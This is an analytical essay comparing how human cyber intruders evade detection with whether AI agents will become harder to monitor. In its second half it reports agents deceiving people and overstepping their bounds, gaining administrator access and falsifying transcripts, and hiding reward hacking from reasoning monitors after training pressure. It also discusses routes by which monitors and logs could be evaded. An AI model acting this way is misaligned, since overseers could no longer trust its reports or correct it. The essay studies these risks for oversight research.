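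### Intruders who stay for months

North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government, also went unnoticed for a median of 122 days in 2025. In several cases the employer took more than a year to notice. They are hard to detect for a different reason from most spies, because the employer gives them a login and expects to see them using it, just as an AI agent's operator does.

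Intruders differ greatly in how long they stay undetected. If every intruder had the same chance of detection each day, and the median time to detection were 14 days, half would remain undetected after two weeks, a quarter after four, and only about one in 70 million after a year. In fact, 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had lasted longer than a year. A single median therefore combines two or more quite different populations, and is a poor guide to how long patient intruders stay.

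The share of intrusions lasting more than a year fell from about 14% in 2020 to 6% in 2025. Defenders may be finding patient intruders sooner, or the number of short intrusions may have grown. Among cases from October 2020 to December 2021, the median intrusion lasted 21 days, but SecurityWeek notes that 8% lasted more than a year and a half.

The 393 days for the BRICKSTORM intrusions, which Mandiant links to suspected Chinese spies, is an average. A few very long cases raise an average more than a median, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 122-day median. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that victims often had no inventory of the unmonitored devices where these intruders stayed. In several cases, the intruders had removed their malware before anyone looked, and investigators found it only in backup copies of the machines.

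The best-known long intrusion of recent years began at SolarWinds, an American company whose software thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. By the company's timeline, intruders entered its systems in September 2019. The following March, the company unknowingly sent out an update containing their code, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke further into a much smaller group of those customers, including about nine federal agencies. Nobody exposed the operation until December 2020, 15 months after the first entry and almost nine months after the update.

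FireEye, the security firm that then owned Mandiant, discovered the SolarWinds intrusion after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. It asked the employee, who knew nothing about the phone, and the investigation led back to the SolarWinds update. After FireEye published what it had found, thousands of other organisations learned within days that they had installed the same code, so their dwell times all ended together.

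The US Department of Justice had nearly discovered the breach seven months earlier. According to a 2023 report in *Wired*, its staff noticed odd traffic in May 2020 from a server running a trial version of the SolarWinds software. They had a record and an alert, and they brought in outside investigators and contacted SolarWinds, but nobody understood what they were seeing or found the cause. The US Government Accountability Office later reviewed the response and found that agencies had preserved very different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

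Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to the Chinese state, stayed hidden even longer. Microsoft named the group in May 2023 after finding it in the networks of American utilities, transport and communications companies. In February 2024, US agencies reported that it had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies had earlier warned that default log settings recorded only a limited amount of the group's activity, because it relied mainly on software already installed on those networks. Missing logs may also be why the agencies could give only a minimum for how long it stayed.

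The group stayed for more than 300 days at one victim, a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The utility found out in November 2023, when the FBI called. It had lacked the means to raise an alarm, and an organisation of that size might never have found the intruders alone.

### What groups do after exposure

The best way to see whether intruders learn from getting caught is to look at what they do after a security company publishes a report about them. These reports usually list indicators of compromise, which are details such as web addresses and file hashes that reveal a particular group's presence. Defenders use them to search their own networks, but the group can read them too. Virus Bulletin's *VB2016 paper* (2017) introduces an argument by two industry veterans, Gadi Evron and Inbar Raz, that such reports give attackers free quality control, because they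 often respond quickly and stop making the mistakes that gave them away.

An early example is APT1, a group that Mandiant linked to the Chinese government in a February 2013 report containing thousands of indicators. CRN's *Mandiant* quotes a later update in which the company said the group was still attacking a wide range of industries but had shifted noticeably towards new tools and infrastructure. Mandiant was judging the effect of its own report, and its update did not establish whether the new tools made the group harder to find.

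Broader reviews reached similar conclusions. A project at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2020) examined disclosures about nine groups, including Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean ones and a criminal gang. It found that disclosure generally failed to stop a group or disrupt it for long, but often caused some short-term friction. The effect varied with who made the disclosure and how much it covered. Disclosure might also make groups more resilient, since they have to rebuild anyway.

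Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* reports a review by the defence company BAE Systems, which found that some early cyber-spying groups went quiet after being exposed, most changed their infrastructure and a few retaliated. BAE Systems also thought that other groups had copied methods they read about, but found this hard to prove. If they did, a group can learn from another group's exposure without being caught itself. The review did not measure how much harder the groups became to detect.

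The clearest figure for how fast intruders respond to exposure comes from COLDRIVER, a Russian state group that spies on dissidents, policy advisers and campaigners. Google publicly described the group's LOSTKEYS malware in May 2025. *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025) reports that the group was using new malware five days later, and that by October Google had not seen LOSTKEYS again. That is very fast, but the five days cover only the switch, and Google does not know how long the new malware had been in development. If it was already finished, exposure changed its release date and the group learned little.

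Intruders can also react before anyone publishes a report about them. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders installed a new version of their malware after the victim had begun investigating. Yoder and colleagues conclude that the intruders were watching the response and could adapt quickly. The investigators never saw the group use the same web domain or the same copy of its malware against more than one victim, so indicators from one victim were of little use for detecting the group at the next.

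All these accounts share a weakness, because the group may have been about to change anyway. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* tests for this by reconstructing when published indicators were in malicious use, up to 150 days before and after publication. The researchers call it the first empirical assessment linking the publication of threat intelligence to attackers' behaviour.

Most of the indicators pointed to resources that the attackers had abandoned before publication. One threat intelligence provider published its indicators 30 days after the attackers' activity peaked. Whether an indicator had been published did little to explain when attackers used it, and the researchers suspect that other factors played a role.

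This is a good reason to distrust claims that a group promptly changed its infrastructure in response to a report. An observer who started watching on the day of the report would see activity fall and attribute the fall to the report. The study tracked indicators, which groups replace routinely, so it does not rule out other responses to exposure, such as training staff or choosing less well-monitored targets.

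### The pyramid of pain

Defenders often use the "pyramid of pain", devised by the security researcher David Bianco, to explain why some clues expire sooner than others. It ranks clues by how much trouble attackers have when defenders block them. In the usual account, given in *Enhancing the STIX Representation of MITRE ATT&CK for Group Filtering* (2022), file hashes, network addresses and domain names are near the bottom. A group's tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the way it works, are at the top. To escape detection at that level, attackers would have to change nearly everything they do.

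*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) estimates how long an attacker would need to evade detection at each level. An attacker can get round a file hash in under an hour and a network address in a day or two, but may need months to redesign an operation so that its general behaviour no longer gives it away. These times were not observed in real groups, so they can't serve as a measured learning rate.

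Fairly good evidence supports the pyramid's claim that the indicators at its bottom are easy to replace. Most of the indicators in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* were out of date on publication, and the BRICKSTORM intruders didn't reuse theirs. Neither finding shows how much effort replacing them takes.

The top is harder to test. *Advanced Persistent Threats Attribution* (Saha, 2025), a doctoral thesis, compared published profiles of groups' behaviour and tools and found that most groups had no distinctive signature. If many groups behave alike, an investigator can't reliably tell which one was responsible. This hinders attribution more than detection, since a rule that recognises behaviour common to 20 groups would be more useful to a defender than one that recognises a single group. The profiles also depend on what analysts chose to write down, so two groups may look alike partly because their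 descriptions lack detail.

Searching for intruders by their behaviour also produces false alarms, because it flags administrators too. Mandiant reports that both spies and criminals increasingly work with legitimate tools that administrators use. Yoder and colleagues still recommend searching for patterns of behaviour, and consider it necessary against BRICKSTORM because the other clues expire or never appear. Their advice is sensible, but they give it because the alternatives fail, and nobody has shown that a group needs months to adapt to it.

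### Experiments with attackers

An experiment can avoid some of these problems, because researchers decide what the attackers face and can watch them throughout. The Tularosa study is one of the largest. More than 130 professional penetration testers, who break into systems for a living with the owners' permission, each spent two days attacking a copy of the same simulated network. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes how the researchers divided them into four groups:

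- One group's network contained decoys, which are fake machines that look like real targets.
- A second group had no decoys but heard that there might be deception.
- A third group had decoys and also heard about the deception.
- The control group had no decoys and heard nothing.

The researchers recorded the testers' keystrokes and screens, as well as the network traffic and alerts that a defender would normally have. Both the decoys and the warnings affected how far the professional testers got towards compromising real targets, and even a false warning could slow them down. Testers who believed they were facing deception expressed confusion and self-doubt more often, and became frustrated.

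A decoy also detects intruders, because people with a legitimate purpose have little reason to touch it. The study measured how professionals performed when they suspected a trap, but it covered only two days of work, too short a time to show whether they would become better at avoiding traps over months. Suspicion in a laboratory may also work differently from suspicion in a real intrusion, where the attacker could go to prison or leave for an easier target.

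Researchers can study real intruders with a honeypot, a computer set up for people to attack. In 2014, Maimon and colleagues published two experiments with 86 and 502 such computers, which recorded about 4,800 break-ins in total. Some of the computers displayed a legal warning after an intruder got in. The warning shortened break-ins, but it didn't reduce their number or make intruders leave at once.

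This is better evidence of cause and effect than most accounts of exposed groups, because the computers were otherwise similar and only some showed the warning. But the intruders were people who happened to find poorly protected machines. A state spy would probably choose targets more carefully and might recognise a honeypot.

Neither experiment shows how the stealth of experts compares with that of novices, and incident data don't show it either. In 2025, spies stayed hidden for a median of 122 days and ransomware gangs for nine, but the gangs intend to reveal themselves, so the difference reflects the groups' goals at least as much as their skill. A fair comparison would give experts and novices the same network and the same goal, and measure how soon a defender noticed each group.

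Mandiant reports that its expert testers, whom clients hire to attack their systems, typically reach their goals in five to seven days. In the same report, the median intruder went undetected for ten days. A skilled attacker can therefore often finish before a typical victim notices, without being unusually good at hiding. But the testers' figure measures only how quickly they work, and there is no matching figure for beginners.

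### Looking for a learning rate

Some changes in attackers' behaviour have been measured. BEACON, part of the commercial security-testing product Cobalt Strike, is also used by attackers. It appeared in 28% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2021, 15% in 2022, 10% in 2023, 5% in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Better detection of BEACON might explain the decline, but intruders may also have found a cheaper or better tool, or different groups may have replaced those that preferred it.

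Email phishing fell from 22% of intrusions in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while attackers increasingly telephoned their victims instead. Kutscher links the change to better automated controls on email, which would mean that attackers moved to where the defences were weaker. However, Mandiant also refined its categories for these attacks in the latest report, which may account for some of the change.

Criminals have also reorganised how they work together. One group often breaks into a network and passes its access to another. The median time from the first group's entry to the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mostly because groups now cooperate more closely. Some install their partner's software during the first break-in. Defenders therefore have very little time to respond to a minor alert, but the faster hand-over is weak evidence about whether either group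 has become harder to detect.

These figures do not give a rate of learning. COLDRIVER replaced its malware in five days through a single group's decision, while BEACON took four years to fade from common use as hundreds of groups made their own choices. Neither figure measures how much less likely an intruder was to get caught afterwards.

Dwell times come closer to measuring that, but they depend on the defenders' skill as well as the intruders'. If an intruder has the same chance *h* of detection every day, the median dwell time *T* satisfies (1 − *h*)^*T* = ½. A median of 122 days then corresponds to a daily chance of about 0.6%. Suppose that over five years intruders learn to halve the number of suspicious signals they produce, while defenders learn to recognise twice as large a share of those that remain. The daily chance and the median would stay the same, even though both sides had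 improved a lot.

The evidence therefore does not support any figure for how fast human intruders learn to avoid detection. It supports only the weaker conclusions that some groups can replace exposed tools within days, that most groups keep operating after being exposed, and that indicators attackers can easily change are often out of date by the time defenders receive them. To measure the rate, researchers would have to let the same attackers repeatedly attack an unchanged defence, tell them after each attempt what had given them away, and record how often the defence caught them the next time.

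## Whether greater competence makes agents harder to detect

Nobody has measured how fast human intruders learn to hide, and the known break-ins by AI agents go back less than a year. With so little data, the case that agents will become harder to detect is mainly an argument with four premises:

1. Agents that are more skilled at their tasks will also be more skilled at concealment.
2. Agents will sometimes have a reason to conceal what they do.
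3. The records that would reveal misbehaviour are within their reach.
4. Detection will not improve as fast as concealment.

If all four premises are true, the share of misbehaviour that somebody detects should fall as agents improve. But someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it were true, would give all four together only a 41% chance. Detection could also get worse for reasons outside the argument, such as agents producing more transcripts than anyone can check, so a false premise would weaken the argument without showing that agents will stay easy to catch.

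### Skill at tasks and skill at concealment

The best evidence on both kinds of skill comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start an unauthorised "rogue deployment" and keep it going against different levels of security.

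METR combined this information with results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. 80,000 Hours' recorded commentary, *Landmark new METR report*, describes the agents as "brilliant idiots in data centres". They did best on tasks where progress is easy to verify, such as rebuilding a program or finding a flaw in one. Their weaknesses included strategic judgement and stealth.

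METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In an active investigation, staff already suspect something, so the conclusion does not address how long a deployment might run before anyone became suspicious.

The exercise was also less independent than an audit. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and companies could remove non-public information about themselves. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment, but it stands by its conclusions. The finding on stealth is probably more reliable than most, because METR could test the models itself, whereas it relied more on the companies for information about their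 monitoring.

In May, METR wrote that it expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months", and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It does not appear to have published a second edition by early December, so there are no comparable results against which to check the forecast.

METR's other publications since then cover only parts of the question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills public models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early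 warning threshold. Neither publication tested stealth. In October, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems still seem "relatively bad" at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

Rein's judgement is some evidence that concealment had not improved dramatically in the five months after METR's forecast. But, like METR's catalogue, it is based only on incidents that people had discovered.

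Growth in task skill is much easier to document than growth in concealment. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, reports that Claude could make the code for training a small model run three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models. The comparison shows how fast one skill can grow when success has a clear score, but it doesn't show how fast agents will get better at concealment.

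At least one ability that matters for concealment does not closely follow general competence. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) compares models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can control what appears in its written reasoning. In October, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, still had the highest score, and even weaker Gemini models did better than OpenAI's. How a company builds or trains its models may therefore matter more than how capable they are. This is evidence against the premise that greater competence makes agents harder to detect, but it isn't reassuring, because the benchmark did not exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out and the model was in use for some time before anyone knew how well it could control its written reasoning.

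As agents get better at almost everything else, they will probably also get better at anticipating an observer. It is therefore plausible that they will become harder to detect over the long run, though there is little evidence on how fast this will happen. To go undetected, an agent only has to be better at concealment than its monitors are at detection, and in January there was no monitoring.

### Reasons to conceal

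The agents in this year's break-ins had little obvious reason to hide, since their task was to hack. Outside artificial scenarios, METR also found no case of an agent taking extreme action to gain long-term power.

But the premise does not require an agent that wants power. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the task or appear to finish it. An agent that gets credit for appearing to succeed has an everyday reason not to disclose that it cheated. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so this finding comes mostly from agents doing real work or taking ordinary tests.

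Greater competence could make agents less tempted to cheat, since an agent that can solve a problem honestly has no need to. But people give more competent agents harder problems, so the temptation may remain. Even if agents did misbehave less often, that would not determine what share of their misbehaviour people detect.

Training can also teach a model to conceal things without giving it any motive to do so. In October, Google disclosed that during one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng). Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of it in the model's solutions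 became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what these percentages imply together, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts on a set of tasks at the start of training, and that this number then grew by 26%, as the signs in its solutions did.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
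| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, the unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

The growth in total cheating in Google's figures is important, because the silent share can rise even when a model cheats less. That would happen if training eliminated most of the shortcuts the model talked about and left the silent ones alone.

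After Google stopped the grading system from seeing the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate throughout a comparable run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the other run. It is weaker evidence about competence, because the change came from what the training rewarded, and a less capable model might have learned the same habit.

The penalty made the model's reasoning a worse guide to what it had done, but its shortcuts remained detectable. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them at the end of the run, and Google could count the others because they were visible in the solutions.

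Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That rule may not be enough. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (CoT, or chain of thought, means written reasoning) describes small experiments in which penalising what a model wrote in its final answer also changed its reasoning. In one puzzle, the model had to find the largest island in a grid and could see the answer-checking code, which contained the solution. Early in training its reasoning mentioned this code, but later it worked through the puzzle without mentioning it.

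One likely explanation is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in one carries over to the other. The puzzles were far simpler than the tasks leading models perform, and the effect could be much smaller in practice. Still, every developer penalises bad final answers in some way, so even a small effect would be hard to avoid.

Some evidence suggests that agents do not have a general habit of concealment. Google built tests to tempt Gemini 4 Argon into sabotaging safety monitoring, and Dragan and Popa report that it did not, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. But the premise is only that agents will sometimes have reason to conceal things, and it has the strongest evidence of the four. There is much less evidence that agents want to hide from human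 investigators than from automated graders.

### Records within reach

A developer normally owns the machines its agents run on, so it decides what those machines record and can store transcripts where the agents cannot alter them. The UK AI Security Institute benefited from this control in July. It could read its agent's plans to deceive people on GitHub because the agent never tampered with the institute's records.

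OpenAI also owned its machines, but its agents gained administrator access to an internal server and later obtained credentials for a monitoring tool's sensors. Some of them falsified parts of their transcripts. Owning a machine therefore offers limited protection if agents can gain control of it.

Rein similarly concludes that records are useful against a hostile agent only if the agent cannot subvert them. Rein therefore recommends that developers treat everything an agent produces, including its transcripts and reasoning, as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display this material as carefully as any other critical security system. The display matters because investigators usually see a transcript through a viewer or a summary, and an accurate file is of little use if the program that presents it is unreliable.

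An agent that is bad at stealth can still threaten records, because reaching them depends partly on hacking skill. Developers deliberately test for this skill, and agents have already been good enough at it to get onto machines that were supposed to be closed to them. Greater hacking skill therefore directly endangers the evidence, even if somebody notices the break-in.

People may also give agents access. Hobbhahn cites an Anthropic estimate that Claude now leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). If agents maintain most of a company's software, someone will eventually ask one to repair the logging system, which will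 require access to it.

A company can refuse to allow this, or require a person to approve every change to the systems that hold evidence. That would slow the work down, which matters to companies in a race, but they can choose to accept the delay. Whether the records are within reach therefore depends heavily on how each company arranges its systems. The premise is currently true of only some records, and a developer could make it false of many more without new research.

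### Whether detection can keep up

Advances that make agents more capable should also make monitors more capable, because a developer can have its newest model read its agents' transcripts. Rein links to a case in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. That is far better than the company managed before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run, so nearly all the delay came after the review had begun. We also can't tell from one detected case how many others the monitor missed.

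Organisations can improve quickly after an alarming incident. The UK institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and was able to resume most of the paused tests.

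Much of this progress comes from applying existing methods. A company can catch much more misbehaviour by reviewing all its transcripts instead of a sample, but it can make that gain only once. Further gains have to come from recognising misbehaviour better, which is harder. Detection could therefore improve faster than concealment for a year or two and then fall behind, so early success would be a poor guide to later results.

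Stored transcripts give defenders another advantage. If an agent fools this year's monitor, next year's monitor can reread the transcript, provided the developer has kept it. Rereading can't undo the harm, but it makes permanent concealment much harder than temporary concealment, because the agent would also have to fool monitors that do not exist yet. In August, Anthropic discovered a break-in from January, which shows that old transcripts can still reveal serious misbehaviour, although in that case nobody had read them the first time.

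The main reason to doubt that monitors will keep up is that the best ones depend on written reasoning. METR was confident in them early this year partly because the design of each company's most capable model prevented it from carrying out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. In September, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed news reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If so, METR's finding may not apply to Astra, and someone would have to test how much serious reasoning it can do without writing it down.

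*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute's tests of new models show many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

A more capable monitor may not make up for this. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may find the agent's excuses convincing, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did in the METR and Redwood investigation. It also cannot read reasoning the agent never wrote down. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, which makes it hard to say how fast detection is improving.

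This is the least settled of the four premises. Coverage and response times are improving from a low base, while the most informative source of evidence seems to be getting worse. Which matters more will probably depend on the type of misbehaviour. An agent that deletes a database leaves damage that a monitor can recognise without reading the agent's reasoning. But an agent that does slightly worse research than it could may look normal in its actions.

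### How far the comparison with human intruders holds

The history of human intruders somewhat supports the pessimistic argument. Patient spies still stay hidden for months, and some groups replace exposed tools within days. But AI agents differ from human intruders in some ways that help defenders and some that hurt them.

A company that discovers a human intruder usually has to work backwards from the oldest trace it can find. The developer of an AI agent can have a record that begins before the agent does anything, so it includes the first unauthorised act and everything that led up to it. Outside victims don't have this record, so to them an agent is much like any other intruder until its operator comes forward.

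Developers can also rerun an agent, so they can fairly easily measure whether newer models are better at avoiding detection. They can keep the defences fixed, run the same model a thousand times, count how often the monitor catches it, and repeat the test with the next model. This would show how quickly models improve at avoiding detection, a rate that is missing for humans. The main difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests, so an agent might behave differently when the stakes are real.

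Most agents also begin each run with no memory of the last one, so unlike a human group, they don't remember what got them caught. They can compensate by leaving notes for one another, as they did on OpenAI's message board, but today these notes are mostly in text that people can read. Taylor, of the UK institute, warns that future systems may store memories in forms that are harder to interpret, or may keep learning between sessions. Agents would then be more like a human group that learns from experience, and investigators would find it harder to discover what they had learned.

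Agents work fast, so if defenders took as long to find them as they take to find typical human intruders, the agents would usually have finished by then.

It is less clear whether larger groups of agents are easier or harder to detect. Kokotajlo expects companies that automate AI research to run groups hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. In July, the agents were discovered partly because there were so many of them that they crashed a server. But copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, so a monitor that overlooks one copy may overlook them all. For the same reason, a company that catches one copy learns something about all the others, which gives defenders an advantage.

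Larger groups would also be harder to understand. Kokotajlo fears that people would come to depend on AI to explain what such a group was doing. The METR and Redwood investigators already relied on AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face attack.

The biggest difference between AI agents and human intruders is that a developer shapes both its agents and the monitors that watch them. The developer can use training to try to remove the agents' wish to misbehave, which no victim of human intruders can do. But training also creates a risk that human defenders do not face. Suppose a developer finds ten cases of cheating and trains the model until its monitor finds none. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may still cheat in ways that the monitor doesn't recognise. In Google's run, training pushed a model at least part of the way towards the second outcome.

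A misbehaving agent may be more like a dishonest employee than a burglar. Hobbhahn describes AI models that deceive their developers as a new kind of insider threat, because they appear to help while working against the people they serve. An insider has a login, a reason to be there and some knowledge of the company's habits. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases had all three, and they typically went unnoticed for months. An agent's employer, however, can read every command the agent issues and, for now, much of the reasoning behind it. If the agent learned to hide its reasoning, the employer would lose much of this advantage.

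### What experts expect

*Loss of Oversight*, the UK institute's May report, is the broadest collection of expert opinion on these questions. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and combined the interviews with a literature review and their own analysis.

Taylor and colleagues concluded that current methods of overseeing AI largely work, but rely on properties of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers take effective action. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Its ratings cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research, and a rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity in that time.

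The experts disagreed on several points, and UK AISI gives four examples:

- Will models that reason internally replace models that reason in text? If they do, one of the strongest sources of evidence will disappear.
- Can developers prevent harm by watching what a model does and blocking or reversing suspicious actions, without knowing how it reasons?
- Do tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal how it would act in real use?
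- If a developer trains a model to be honest and open about its reasoning, will it stay that way outside training?

The disagreement about monitoring actions matters most for detection, because actions are the evidence left if written reasoning becomes useless. Taylor and colleagues take a middle position, treating action monitoring alone as a baseline that works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but is not sufficient in general. This fits the 2026 incidents well, since an attack on a real company can look much like the hacking that a test permits.

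The published summaries don't give the number of experts on each side of these disputes, and the 25 people the institute chose to interview would be too few for a reliable poll anyway. The interviews are more useful for showing what would change an expert's mind. For example, someone who expects reasoning to stay in text has good reason to worry less about the next few years than someone who expects it to become hidden.

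In a personal view published separately, Taylor is fairly positive about current oversight. He calls it "not great, not terrible" and thinks that people can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things. Models with a fault they are unaware of are harder to catch, since they can't admit to it or reveal it in their reasoning. But he suspects that researchers are "playing on easy-mode" and that oversight will get harder, mainly because models will become better at subverting it and will do work that people find harder to understand.

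Hobbhahn told the Senate subcommittee that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are already degrading. A briefing from the UK's House of Lords Library says that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control are improving, but that nobody knows how quickly they will advance or whether models would use them. Experts therefore disagree about when loss of control will become a serious risk, if it ever does.

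None of these views depends on agents being good at hiding today, and none treats their current weakness as permanent. They differ mainly on how long that weakness will last and whether developers will use the time well.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep their most informative monitoring channels out of training, so that a model never learns to satisfy them. They also want developers to keep models' reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. Taylor lists logging and incident response among the areas researchers have neglected.

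Developers don't routinely measure many of the properties that oversight depends on, so UK AISI warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed. A company might keep relying on a monitor for months after its models had learned to reason in ways the monitor couldn't detect, and mistake the falling number of alerts for a sign that the models were behaving better.
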